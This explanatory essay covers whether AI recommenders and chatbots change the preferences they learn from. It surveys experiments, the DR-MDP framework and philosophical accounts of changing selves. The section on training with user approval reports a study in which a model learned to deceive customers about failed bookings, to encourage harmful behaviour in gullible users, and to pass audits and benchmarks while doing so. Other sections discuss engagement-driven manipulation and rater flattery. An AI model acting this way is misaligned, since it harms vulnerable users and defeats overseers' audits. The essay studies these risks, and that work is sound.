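The results about assistance and about learning from demonstrations come from proofs and simulations, not from experiments with people. Giles and Chan explain that they used simulated learners because nobody knows a real person's true reward function or how that person learns, so they could not have checked the observer's answers. Researchers could solve part of this problem by paying people according to a scoring rule, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did by setting the points in their delivery game. The observer would then have to infer the rule from how people's play improved. Such an experiment would test whether the models describe how people learn a game, though people may learn their own tastes differently.

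The observer's extra knowledge also comes from assumptions about how the person learns, so the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified remains. For example, someone who returned to restaurants after meals they disliked and switched after meals they liked would make the same requests as someone with the opposite tastes who followed win-stay-lose-shift.

In all these models, the person's true reward function stays fixed and only her knowledge of it changes. The models therefore assume Plott's discovered preference hypothesis, and any lasting change in her behaviour counts as progress towards knowing her true reward function.

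But repeated experience can also create a taste. A robot might keep serving olives to a woman who dislikes them, to help her find out what she really thinks of them. She might then come to like them only because she kept eating them, and the robot would record a preference it had created.

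## Do AI systems change the preferences they learn from?

The robot that serves olives until its owner likes them is part of a feedback loop. A system shows people options, and their responses become the data that determine what it shows next. If the options also change what people prefer, the system is learning from preferences it helped to create.

A feedback loop can distort the data even if people's preferences stay fixed. Suppose a listener likes jazz and folk equally, and a music service starts with one recorded click from her on each. It picks the genre of each new song at random, in proportion to her past clicks, and she clicks on half of whatever it plays. An early run of jazz clicks leads the service to play more jazz, which leads to more jazz clicks. Mathematicians call this process Pólya's urn. In the long run, jazz's share of her clicks is equally likely to settle anywhere between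 0% and 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one genre will end up with more than 90% of them. The service can correct for this if it also records what it played, because it can then compare her click rates, which are the same for both genres. But if hearing more jazz made her like jazz more, this correction would not recover her original taste.

When people do change, it matters how long the change lasts. Someone may answer differently while using a system because she can see its suggestions. Her priorities may stay different for a few minutes afterwards, or her values may change for years. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to test people again after they stop using the system and compare them with a randomly chosen group that did not use it.

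### Recommendations to simulated users

A recommender system that plans ahead can increase engagement by changing its users' preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues studied this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022).

Each simulated user's preferences are represented as a direction, and so is each item. The closer the two directions, the more the user values the item. Users choose by the Boltzmann formula, and their preferences gradually move towards ones that they expect the recommender to satisfy. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees. The researchers made users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, which makes them easier to serve.

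One recommender maximised engagement at the next step, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. The researchers also trained a version of each with a penalty for changing users' preferences. These versions got extra credit for items that suited users' initial preferences, and for items that suited the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations.

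| Preferences used to judge the items | Next step | Long run | Next step, with penalty | Long run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-run recommender scores 7.49 by users' current preferences but −0.08 by their initial ones. Its users come to enjoy items that, on balance, would have been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty lowers the score by current preferences to 5.28 and raises the score by initial preferences to 6.21. The next-step recommender scores only 1.99 by users' initial preferences, even though it does not plan to change their preferences.

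These results show that a recommender could manipulate its users' preferences, but not how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would gain by doing so. They also trained the penalised recommenders on the three measures in the table, so the higher scores show that the training worked, not that users were better off. A penalty like this would also count against a recommender that helped someone discover a love of opera.

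A real company would not know how its users' preferences change. The researchers therefore fitted a model to 7,500 simulated users' choices and trained new recommenders on that model. Measured by users' initial preferences, the long-run recommender scored 5.61 with the penalty and −1.24 without it. However, this method requires the company to assume how preferences lead to choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it cannot learn this from behaviour alone.

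### Experiments on real feeds

Several experiments with real users have found no effect of recommendations on political attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and varied how partisan its recommendations were (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*). In four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

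*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports a much longer and larger experiment on an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For a month, 2 million users received random posts instead of a personalised feed, while 6 million kept the usual feed. People with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts but shared only 20% fewer, because they became more likely to share the ones they saw. Those who had previously seen little toxic content saw slightly more, but did not share more. A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and was precise enough to rule out a difference of five percentage points.

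Kalra concludes that people's existing tastes drive most of their behaviour online. The survey supports this, at least over a month. The study's estimate that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing by only 0.16% is weaker support, because it comes from a model that assumes preferences are fixed.

Removing an algorithm may also fail to undo changes it has already caused. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policies and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those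 who did not. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

The researchers found a likely reason for this asymmetry. The algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them after switching it off. If that is the reason, the null result in India and a similar one from Facebook and Instagram in 2020 do not rule out that those platforms' algorithms had already influenced people. However, only 24% of participants had been using X's chronological feed, which was not the default, and people who choose it may be easier to influence or have more left to discover. Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed people at the end of the seven weeks, not months later. People's opinions may have changed as much because they had new information as because their values changed.

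Musical taste may be easier to shift than political views. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week experiment in which Liang and Willemsen nudged Spotify users to explore. The extra exploration faded, but some of the change in users' listening profiles remained.

Behaviour can also stay changed because the system, rather than the person, has changed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For a week, the platform promoted clips between 1 and 5 a.m. of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. The researchers compared 100,000 users eligible for the promotion with 100,000 who were not. Late-night use rose by 14.75% among eligible users, and their engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

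The platform stopped promoting the clips to each user once one had appeared in her feed. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it. It learned this from their reactions to the clips and then showed them more celebrity videos. This is plausible, since a clip of less than 30 seconds is unlikely to have created a new taste. But the weeks of extra celebrity videos that followed might have created one, and the usage figures would look the same either way.

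### Conversations that shift people's values

A language model can influence people even when it gives no advice. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 US adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to leave a city that their partner likes for a better-paid job elsewhere. Each participant considered three dilemmas in one session. Before giving advice on the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The researchers told the models to help people think and never to recommend anything.

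After each dilemma, participants rated how closely they resembled descriptions of people with various values, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating and then calculated

personal focus = (4 · O + 3 · E)/7 − (5 · C + 5 · T)/10

O stands for openness to change, E for self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), C for conservation (such as security and tradition) and T for concern for others. Each is weighted by the number of questions about it. A positive score means the person values personal interests more than social ones.

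People who talked to a model shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points further towards personal interests than those who read the summary. Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, while unadjusted ratings for concern for others hardly fell. After the third dilemma, for which nobody used AI, the difference between the groups was between −0.06 and +0.08 points.

The researchers describe the shift as temporary, but people who had talked to a model did not return all the way to their starting point. About a third of the narrowing in the gap between the groups occurred because the comparison group also moved towards personal interests, perhaps because thinking about several such dilemmas has that effect. A comparison between two groups of 50 had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 points, so the study could have missed a modest lasting shift. People in the conversation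 groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma, and the extra thinking may explain part of the effect. The researchers did not score which option people recommended, so the study does not show whether the shift changed their advice.

Models that argue for a particular view seem to have longer-lasting effects. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people judged the same 20 moral dilemmas three times. They first judged them alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with a version of GPT-4o before judging it. The researchers had randomly assigned each person to a version that reasoned from moral rules or one that reasoned from consequences. Two weeks after the discussions, the participants judged the dilemmas alone again.

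In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act does enough good to outweigh the harm, and in the other ten it does not. Let a be the share of the first ten in which a person rejects the act, and b the share of the second ten. The standard formulas are

U = b − a

D = a / (1 − U)

U measures how much a person considers consequences, and D measures how much they object to harm as such. Someone who rejects half of the worthwhile harmful acts and 90% of other harmful acts has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

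| Comparison | Difference immediately afterwards | Difference later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal focus: conversation or fixed text | 0.37 to 0.51 | −0.07 to 0.10, one task later |
| D: rule-based or consequence-based model | 0.90 | 0.53, two weeks later |
| U: consequence-based or rule-based model | 0.98 | 0.73, two weeks later |

All the differences in the table are in standard deviations. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, although the difference in D fell by about 40%. Random assignment makes it very likely that the two models caused the differences. But the experiment had no group without AI, so we cannot tell how far each model moved people from where they would otherwise have been. A second experiment, with 274 people, included such a group and found that each model increased the kind of reasoning it was programmed to use, but it did not test people again later.

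It is also unclear whether people's moral outlook had changed or whether they remembered their conclusions about those 20 cases. Retesting them on new dilemmas would help settle this. The second experiment did ask about something new, 11 proposed government policies. According to its statistical analysis, the rule-based model's effect on D made people less willing to vote for each one, including freer abortion and tighter gun control. The researchers suggest that people who object more to causing harm prefer to leave policies as they are. The consequence-based model had no such effect. However, the analysis assumes that nothing else explains the link between D and votes.

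The two studies differ in their conversations and follow-up questions, as well as in how long they followed people. Rahman and colleagues' participants had one neutral conversation and later answered different questions about a new dilemma. Lyu and colleagues' participants had 20 conversations with a model that took sides, and later answered the same questions. The model's stance probably matters. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgments had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. None of these experiments followed people for the months or years needed to show a lasting change of values.

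### Training on users' approval

Lyu and colleagues chose which way their models would push people. A model can also learn to influence people without anyone intending it, if developers train it to earn users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on positive and negative ratings from users simulated by other language models.

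At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use in users who wanted to hear that it was fine, and to tell customers that failed bookings had succeeded. The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations susceptible, and gave them background details that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the others properly. This also happened when the details did not mention gullibility.

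Such behaviour is hard to find by looking at averages or small samples. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no worse on standard tests for flattery and toxic language than it did before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some cases. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk customers out of travelling instead.

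Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so the problem is not limited to one model. But all the users were simulated, so it is unclear how many real people would reward such behaviour. The researchers cite Wen and others (2024), who found that training on feedback from real evaluators can make a model better at persuading them that its wrong answers are right.

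Most of these results concern misleading feedback more than changed preferences. The simulated drug user already wanted encouragement, and the customer wanted a flight throughout. The clearest case of influence involved users who were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made these users more likely to go ahead. They then rated it higher because the researchers had designed the simulation so that harmful choices led to pleasant experiences.

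### Could a whole population converge?

When many people use the same model, it can influence what they write, and developers may keep retraining it on that writing. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence cannot easily change.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes her own imperfect measurements and reports her current belief to the AI, which combines everyone's beliefs and broadcasts the result. People treat the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's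 belief as equal to one's own. The researchers prove that everyone's estimate approaches the truth if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ ≤ 1

and that nobody's does if the product is greater than 1.

The product of the number of people and the two weights is the factor by which the weight of old opinions is multiplied each time they pass through the AI and back. With 100 people, the product is 0.81 when both weights are 0.09 and 1.21 when both are 0.11. If it is below 1, the old opinions fade and new measurements correct early mistakes. If it is above 1, the weight of old opinions grows faster than the new evidence, and the group becomes more and more confident in an estimate that depends on early accidents.

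Weights of 0.1 are higher than they sound because the AI in this example adds up the confidence of 100 people as if they had reached their views separately. If it were only as confident as the average person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The result also concerns beliefs about a fact, and preferences can't be wrong in that way because there is no external truth for them to match. A similar loop could still make an accidental early majority last.

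Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano held opinions on topics such as population decline. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. Because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, the simulation is better evidence of how lock-in might happen than of whether people would behave this way.

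Their evidence from real users is mixed. WildChat records about a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures of variety fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant.

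The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. Variety is also an imperfect measure of agreement. If everyone starts asking a chatbot about the same election, their messages will become less varied even if they disagree as much as ever. People can also move in the same direction without becoming more alike. Rahman and colleagues found that all three chatbots shifted people towards personal interests, but detected no convergence in which values people put first or in the advice they wrote.

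### Effects on the next round of data

An AI system's influence on its users' preferences can mislead developers even when it is too weak to notice in any one person. Suppose that 60% of users prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, and a chatbot gives everyone long answers. Each year, a tenth of those who still prefer short answers get used to long ones and come to prefer them. After five years, 76% of users will prefer long answers. The developer's annual survey will show approval rising from 60% to 76%, although the chatbot has not improved.

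Rahman and colleagues warn that a survey of someone's values taken right after a conversation may partly reflect the conversation. They suggest measuring values beforehand, by a separate method, or after a delay. This would reduce the effect of temporary shifts but would not reveal lasting ones.

Many platforms already mix some random items into people's feeds to keep learning about their tastes. This helps with the Pólya's urn problem because the platform sees how people respond to items it would not otherwise have shown them. It does not remove the platform's influence on their tastes, since someone whose taste has changed will respond to the random items according to her new taste.

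To measure influence, the developer needs to treat a group of users differently from the start. If a randomly chosen group had received long and short answers equally often, and 60% still preferred long ones after five years, the developer could attribute the other 16 percentage points to the chatbot. But companies have a commercial reason to avoid such experiments. In Kalra's study, people with random feeds spent 35% less time on the platform.

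## Which preferences should a system serve when they change?

A randomised trial can show that a chatbot changed what its users want, but not whether the chatbot should now serve their old preferences or their new ones. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. Obeying would defeat the purpose of her first instruction, but refusing would overrule an adult's decision about what to eat.

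The case is harder if the assistant helped to change Alice's mind. Suppose developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that calming her worries about her health works better than urging her to eat well. She now eats badly, is content, and approves of what the assistant did, though it would have horrified her beforehand.

### A model of a person who can change

An ordinary MDP has one reward function. The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues propose has a family of them:

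(S, Θ, A, T, R_θ)

S and A are the states of the world and the system's actions, as in an ordinary MDP. Θ is the set of states of mind the person could be in, and R_θ is the reward function she uses to evaluate the system's actions in state of mind θ. The transition rule T covers changes in her state of mind as well as in the world. Each step has one score for each state of mind, because people have views about how others should treat them when they will think differently. For example, a sober person may want her friends to take her car keys when she is drunk, even if she will object at the time.

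When no single policy is best under all these reward functions, the DR-MDP is "normatively ambiguous", and someone has to decide which of them should count. Treating the person's state of mind as part of the world does not avoid this decision. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history can serve as the reward function of an ordinary MDP, as long as the state records that history, but the developer must still supply the rule.

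A "state of mind" here includes beliefs, moods and biases as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards mix them together. The model therefore does not separate a real change of preference from learning or error. Carroll and colleagues would rather not say that someone's reward function has changed when she has only learned a fact or eaten breakfast, but they doubt that developers can reliably tell such cases from real changes of preference.

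Whether a system influenced someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if, compared with a policy of inaction, it changes the probabilities of the states of mind she will pass through. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is best under it influences the person, even as a side effect. Inaction is easy to define for a robot that can stand still, but harder to define for a news feed. It could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random, or having no feed at all, and each baseline would give a different measure of influence.

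### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to normal. Ordinary Bob scores exposure at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. A second example with the same mathematics implies that ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and the conspiracy theorist scores it at −100.

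Suppose Bob's state of mind at the start of each step determines that step's score. The first exposure then subtracts 100 points, and each later one adds 100.

| Number of steps | Total if the system exposes him every time | Total if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |

Over three or more steps, a system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. (One table in the paper's appendix lists the influence as best at every horizon, which these numbers contradict.) Ordinary Bob would give three exposures a total of −300 and doing nothing +30, while the conspiracy theorist would give them +300 and −300.

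Most people would probably side with ordinary Bob. The second example has the same numbers but a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but once she has exercised and feels energetic, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she will be too tired to want it. Here the influence looks helpful, although some people would say the trainer should respect her wish to be left alone.

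A rule that uses only the numbers has to treat Bob and Diana alike, so if it protects Bob, it also leaves Diana inactive. The model omits the information that separates the two cases, such as whether the theories are true and whether Diana asked for a trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the cases, but they doubt that developers of a general-use system could include everything that matters.

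### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues use several small examples to compare eight ways of choosing whose scores count. One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man named Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he never gets started. An assistant could motivate him to start, but he would then hate being a poet. In another example, a reader at first enjoys clickbait more than news, but it leaves him disillusioned with the site, and he gets less out of later recommendations.

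The table shows the best policy under each objective. Where several policies tie, Carroll and colleagues report the one that seems worst.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob, starting as his ordinary self | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Expose him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Expose him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
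| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
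| Privileged | One version that the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every possible version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

#### Scoring each moment as the person lives it

The case for real-time reward is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. But maximizing this reward can lead a system to act against a preference the person holds both before and after she changes. In one of the paper's examples, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before the change, and at 25 and 20 after it, so she always prefers inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points. Influencing her for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, because she scores both options higher after the change.

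The higher total is a reason to change Bob only if 20 points after the change mean more satisfaction than 5 points before it, and nobody has a common scale for checking this. Either version of Bob could also exaggerate his scores. If ordinary Bob knew how the system would use them, he could protect himself by scoring exposure at −10,000. Conspiracy-theorist Bob could answer with an even larger number, and the exaggeration would have no natural limit.

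#### Judging from the end or the beginning

Final reward is appealing because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But a system can then do well by changing the person who looks back. Exposing Bob is best under this objective even with only one step, because the exposure makes him approve of it. Derek's assistant encourages him until the last step and then stops, presumably because his old ambition returns and he looks back approvingly on his years as a poet.

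Using a person's initial scores seems safer, since a system that ignores later scores gains nothing from changing them. But it may still change them while pursuing another goal. Derek is ambitious and initially gives poetry a high score, so the assistant turns him into a poet and keeps him writing, although he now scores each step at −10. Similarly, the trusting reader gets endless clickbait because the system keeps using the tastes he had before he became disillusioned.

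#### Trying to rule out influence

Under the natural-shifts objective, the system uses the scores the person would have given if she had developed without the system's influence. This allows for people growing up and changing their minds, but gives no credit for helping someone develop in a better direction. It also fails to protect Derek, who would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing.

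Constrained real-time reward forbids any policy that changes how the person develops. In most of the paper's examples, only inaction satisfies this rule, and a tutor or therapy chatbot that followed it could hardly do its job. A myopic system optimizes only for the next step, so it has no incentive to change someone for later gain. It can still harm people through actions that work immediately, and it cannot plan.

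A developer could instead serve one version of the person, such as who she would be if she were calm and fully informed. But choosing that version is still difficult. Even a good choice might not prevent unwanted influence, since Derek still ends up an unhappy poet when the system serves his ambitious self.

#### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires a policy π to be at least as good as inaction in the eyes of every version of the person:

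EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the total reward the person expects from policy π when she evaluates it in state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that it could not improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think remaining undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career.

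ParetoUD avoids comparing scores between versions of a person, but it is so cautious that it permits only inaction for both Bob and Diana. It also gives a veto to every version the system could bring about, including those it never would. If some possible course of action would make Diana hate exercise, that version of her could block a nudge that all her likely selves would welcome.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, so the criterion is likely to recommend it often. Inaction does always pass the first part of the test, since it is at least as good as itself. But it fails the second part whenever another policy is better for one of the person's possible selves and no worse for the rest, as in Taylor's case. The criterion is nearly useless unless a person's possible selves agree on something.

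### Reward lock-in

Reward lock-in occurs when a system keeps optimising for the preferences a person had when it learned them, even after those preferences change. Suppose developers learn Bob's reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist, and then build a system to maximise it. The best policy under that function is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he loses interest in them, the system will show them to him again to revive his interest, even though he now objects.

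Collecting new data might not help. If the system has kept Bob as he was, he will tell the developers that he still wants conspiracy theories, and the new data will match the old data. A developer could mistake this for evidence that Bob's preferences are stable.

Carroll and colleagues also describe lock-in in a simple cooking game, in which a player and a robot score points by making soup. They imagine a player who likes delivering finished dishes and does not care about adding onions to the pot. Doing a job makes her like it more, and adding a single onion would move her halfway towards preferring onions. A robot that maximised her initial preferences would have a reason to stop her from ever adding one, even when doing so would improve the team's score. A robot that maximised real-time reward might instead block the plates until she took up onions, because each dish needs three onions,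 which would give her more chances to do something she liked.

A system can lock in a person's preferences without directly blocking change. For example, a therapy chatbot's developers could train a reward model on what a patient called Charlie approves of while he still believes in his unhealthy habits of thought. If they then used that fixed reward model to train the chatbot for long conversations, it might keep encouraging those habits, although Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

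### Planning for longer or shorter periods

Some researchers recommend short planning horizons so that systems don't have time to gain reward by changing people's preferences. Theorem 1 in the paper supports their concern. It covers a person with two possible reward functions in a deterministic environment, where one action changes her from the first to the second and nothing changes her back. If the system can earn a higher average real-time reward after the change than it ever could without it, and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes her.

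This is because changing her loses a finite number of points, while the gain continues. If the change loses 1,000 points and gains a tenth of a point per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 10,000 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, since he can change back, but the arithmetic is similar.

Shortening the planning horizon is not a reliable remedy, though. Clickbait gets clicks immediately and does its damage later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will choose it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a system that plans further ahead could also learn slower ways to influence people, such as making them addicted.

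Some influence is worthwhile only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and 1 point less in each step after that. It is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system only at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong.

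A system may also plan further ahead than its design suggests. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, but it used predictions of how long the viewer would keep watching, which depends on what the system recommends next. Carroll and colleagues argue that repeatedly retraining a system on accurate predictions like these leads towards the same policy as long-term planning, although real recommenders are too complicated for the argument to apply exactly.

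### Which objective does RLHF resemble?

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward, because annotators read a whole answer before judging it. A model could therefore earn higher ratings by winning them over as they read, through flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information.

The match is loose, and it depends on treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a step that might change the annotator's preferences and on assuming that she returns to the same state of mind before reading the next answer. If a whole reply counts as one step, the same training resembles the myopic objective, and the paper lists RLHF under both. The comparisons also assume that the system can tell what state of mind a person is in, that people in the same state change in the same ways, and that training covers all the states the system will encounter. When these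 assumptions fail, the reward model mixes many people's judgments in many states of mind, and training on it amounts to serving a privileged person whom nobody chose and who may not exist.

The incentive also concerns the annotator, who is usually not the user. The comparison explains why RLHF might teach a model to flatter its raters, but it does not show that the model will try to change its users' values. The comparison is closer for systems that learn from their own users. A recommender's objective of maximising clicks over time resembles the real-time objective, since each click reflects the user's taste at that moment.

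### What philosophers say about changing selves

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how a person should weigh her past and future preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that when he was young he wanted above all to be a poet. He wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it, but he has since lost all desire to write poems. Few people would say the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, yet many think they should take account of their future desires. Anyone who says future desires count because they will be one's own has to explain why past desires, which were also one's own, do not.

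Another of Parfit's cases resembles Alice's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit large estates and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he later begs her to agree. In middle age, he asks for her consent. She may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he no longer exists. Alice put her assistant in the wife's position when she told it to refuse her future requests, though Alice had less at stake.

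Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes a compromise, in which a person gives some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. A simplified version for Bob gives weight w to his future self and 1 − w to his present self. If the system exposes him, the present Bob scores this at −100 and the future conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. If the system does nothing, both selves are ordinary Bob and give it 10. Exposure is better when

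−100(1 − w) + 100w > 10

which means when w is greater than 0.55. A system that gives the two selves equal weight would leave him alone, and one that gives 60% to the future self would not.

Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward but think the weights are difficult to choose. If a person sets new weights at every decision, she may keep abandoning her own plans. They also doubt that weights and values are separate. Ordinary Bob's low score for exposure may already reflect how little he cares about the satisfaction of a future conspiracy theorist, in which case applying weights would count his opinion twice.

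L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether people can supply the scores. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned in any other way, and also change what she cares about. Paul's best-known real example is having a child, and her imaginary one is becoming a vampire. In the imaginary case, a person cannot know beforehand what being a vampire is like. Her friends who have become vampires all say it is wonderful, but they are judging with vampires' preferences. Paul thinks a person cannot rationally make such a choice by estimating how good each life would feel to her, but can instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become.

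This is a problem for any objective that uses the initial reward function. If an assistant asks a childless user to rate life as a parent, any rating she gives is partly a guess about what she would value as a parent. Asking parents avoids the guess but brings back the problem with final reward. The problem is easier for people learning which restaurant they like, because eating the meals does not change the standard they use to judge them.

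### When is a change legitimate?

If no version of a person has automatic authority, a developer might look at how the change came about. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Pettigrew replied that a nudge could pass this test by manipulating their judgment. He proposed a stricter test, which requires people to approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues say their veto rule generalises his test to long series of actions.

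Pettigrew's test rules out turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It also rules out some changes that people are later glad of. For example, a teenager may resent piano lessons that she will be grateful for at 30.

Other accounts give less weight to approval and more to the person's own part in the change. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student cannot yet fully explain why this is worth the effort, because she only half understands the values she is working towards. Callard thinks this gradual process can be rational even if no single decision to become a different person could be. Nora Ammann argues that because human values are malleable, aligned AI systems need some way to distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. She emphasises self-determination, including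 whether a person can still reflect on a change and correct its course.

By this standard, a music service could help a listener who asks to learn about opera, as long as it explained its suggestions and made it easy to stop. A service would fail if it filled another listener's playlist with opera without telling her, because opera fans cancel less often, even if she came to like opera just as much. Both listeners would have the same playlists and tastes, so a developer could not use listening data to distinguish the two cases. The developer could do so by recording what the service told each listener and what she could refuse.

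But people participate in changes to their preferences to varying degrees. Diana may have chosen her trainer freely and still feel pushed by its fourth message of the evening. People can also take an active part in changes that most others would consider harmful, as some cult recruits do.

### Standards for a role

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), question whether satisfying preferences should be the aim at all. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats preferences as an adequate representation of human values, and satisfying them as both the mark of human rationality and the proper target for AI. A preference records that someone ranks one option above another but not why, and it forces a ranking even where she thinks two values, such as loyalty and honesty, have no common measure. Rational choice theory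 also sets no standard for which preferences are acceptable to have.

They propose that AI systems should follow standards that suit their social roles and that the people affected have agreed on. This gives a plausible answer to the puzzle about Bob and Diana. A personal trainer's job includes pushing people to do things they do not feel like doing, within limits that clients and trainers broadly understand. A news feed has no such role, and few people would agree to a standard that let it change their view of the world to keep them watching. The two systems can therefore be allowed to do different things even though the reward numbers are identical.

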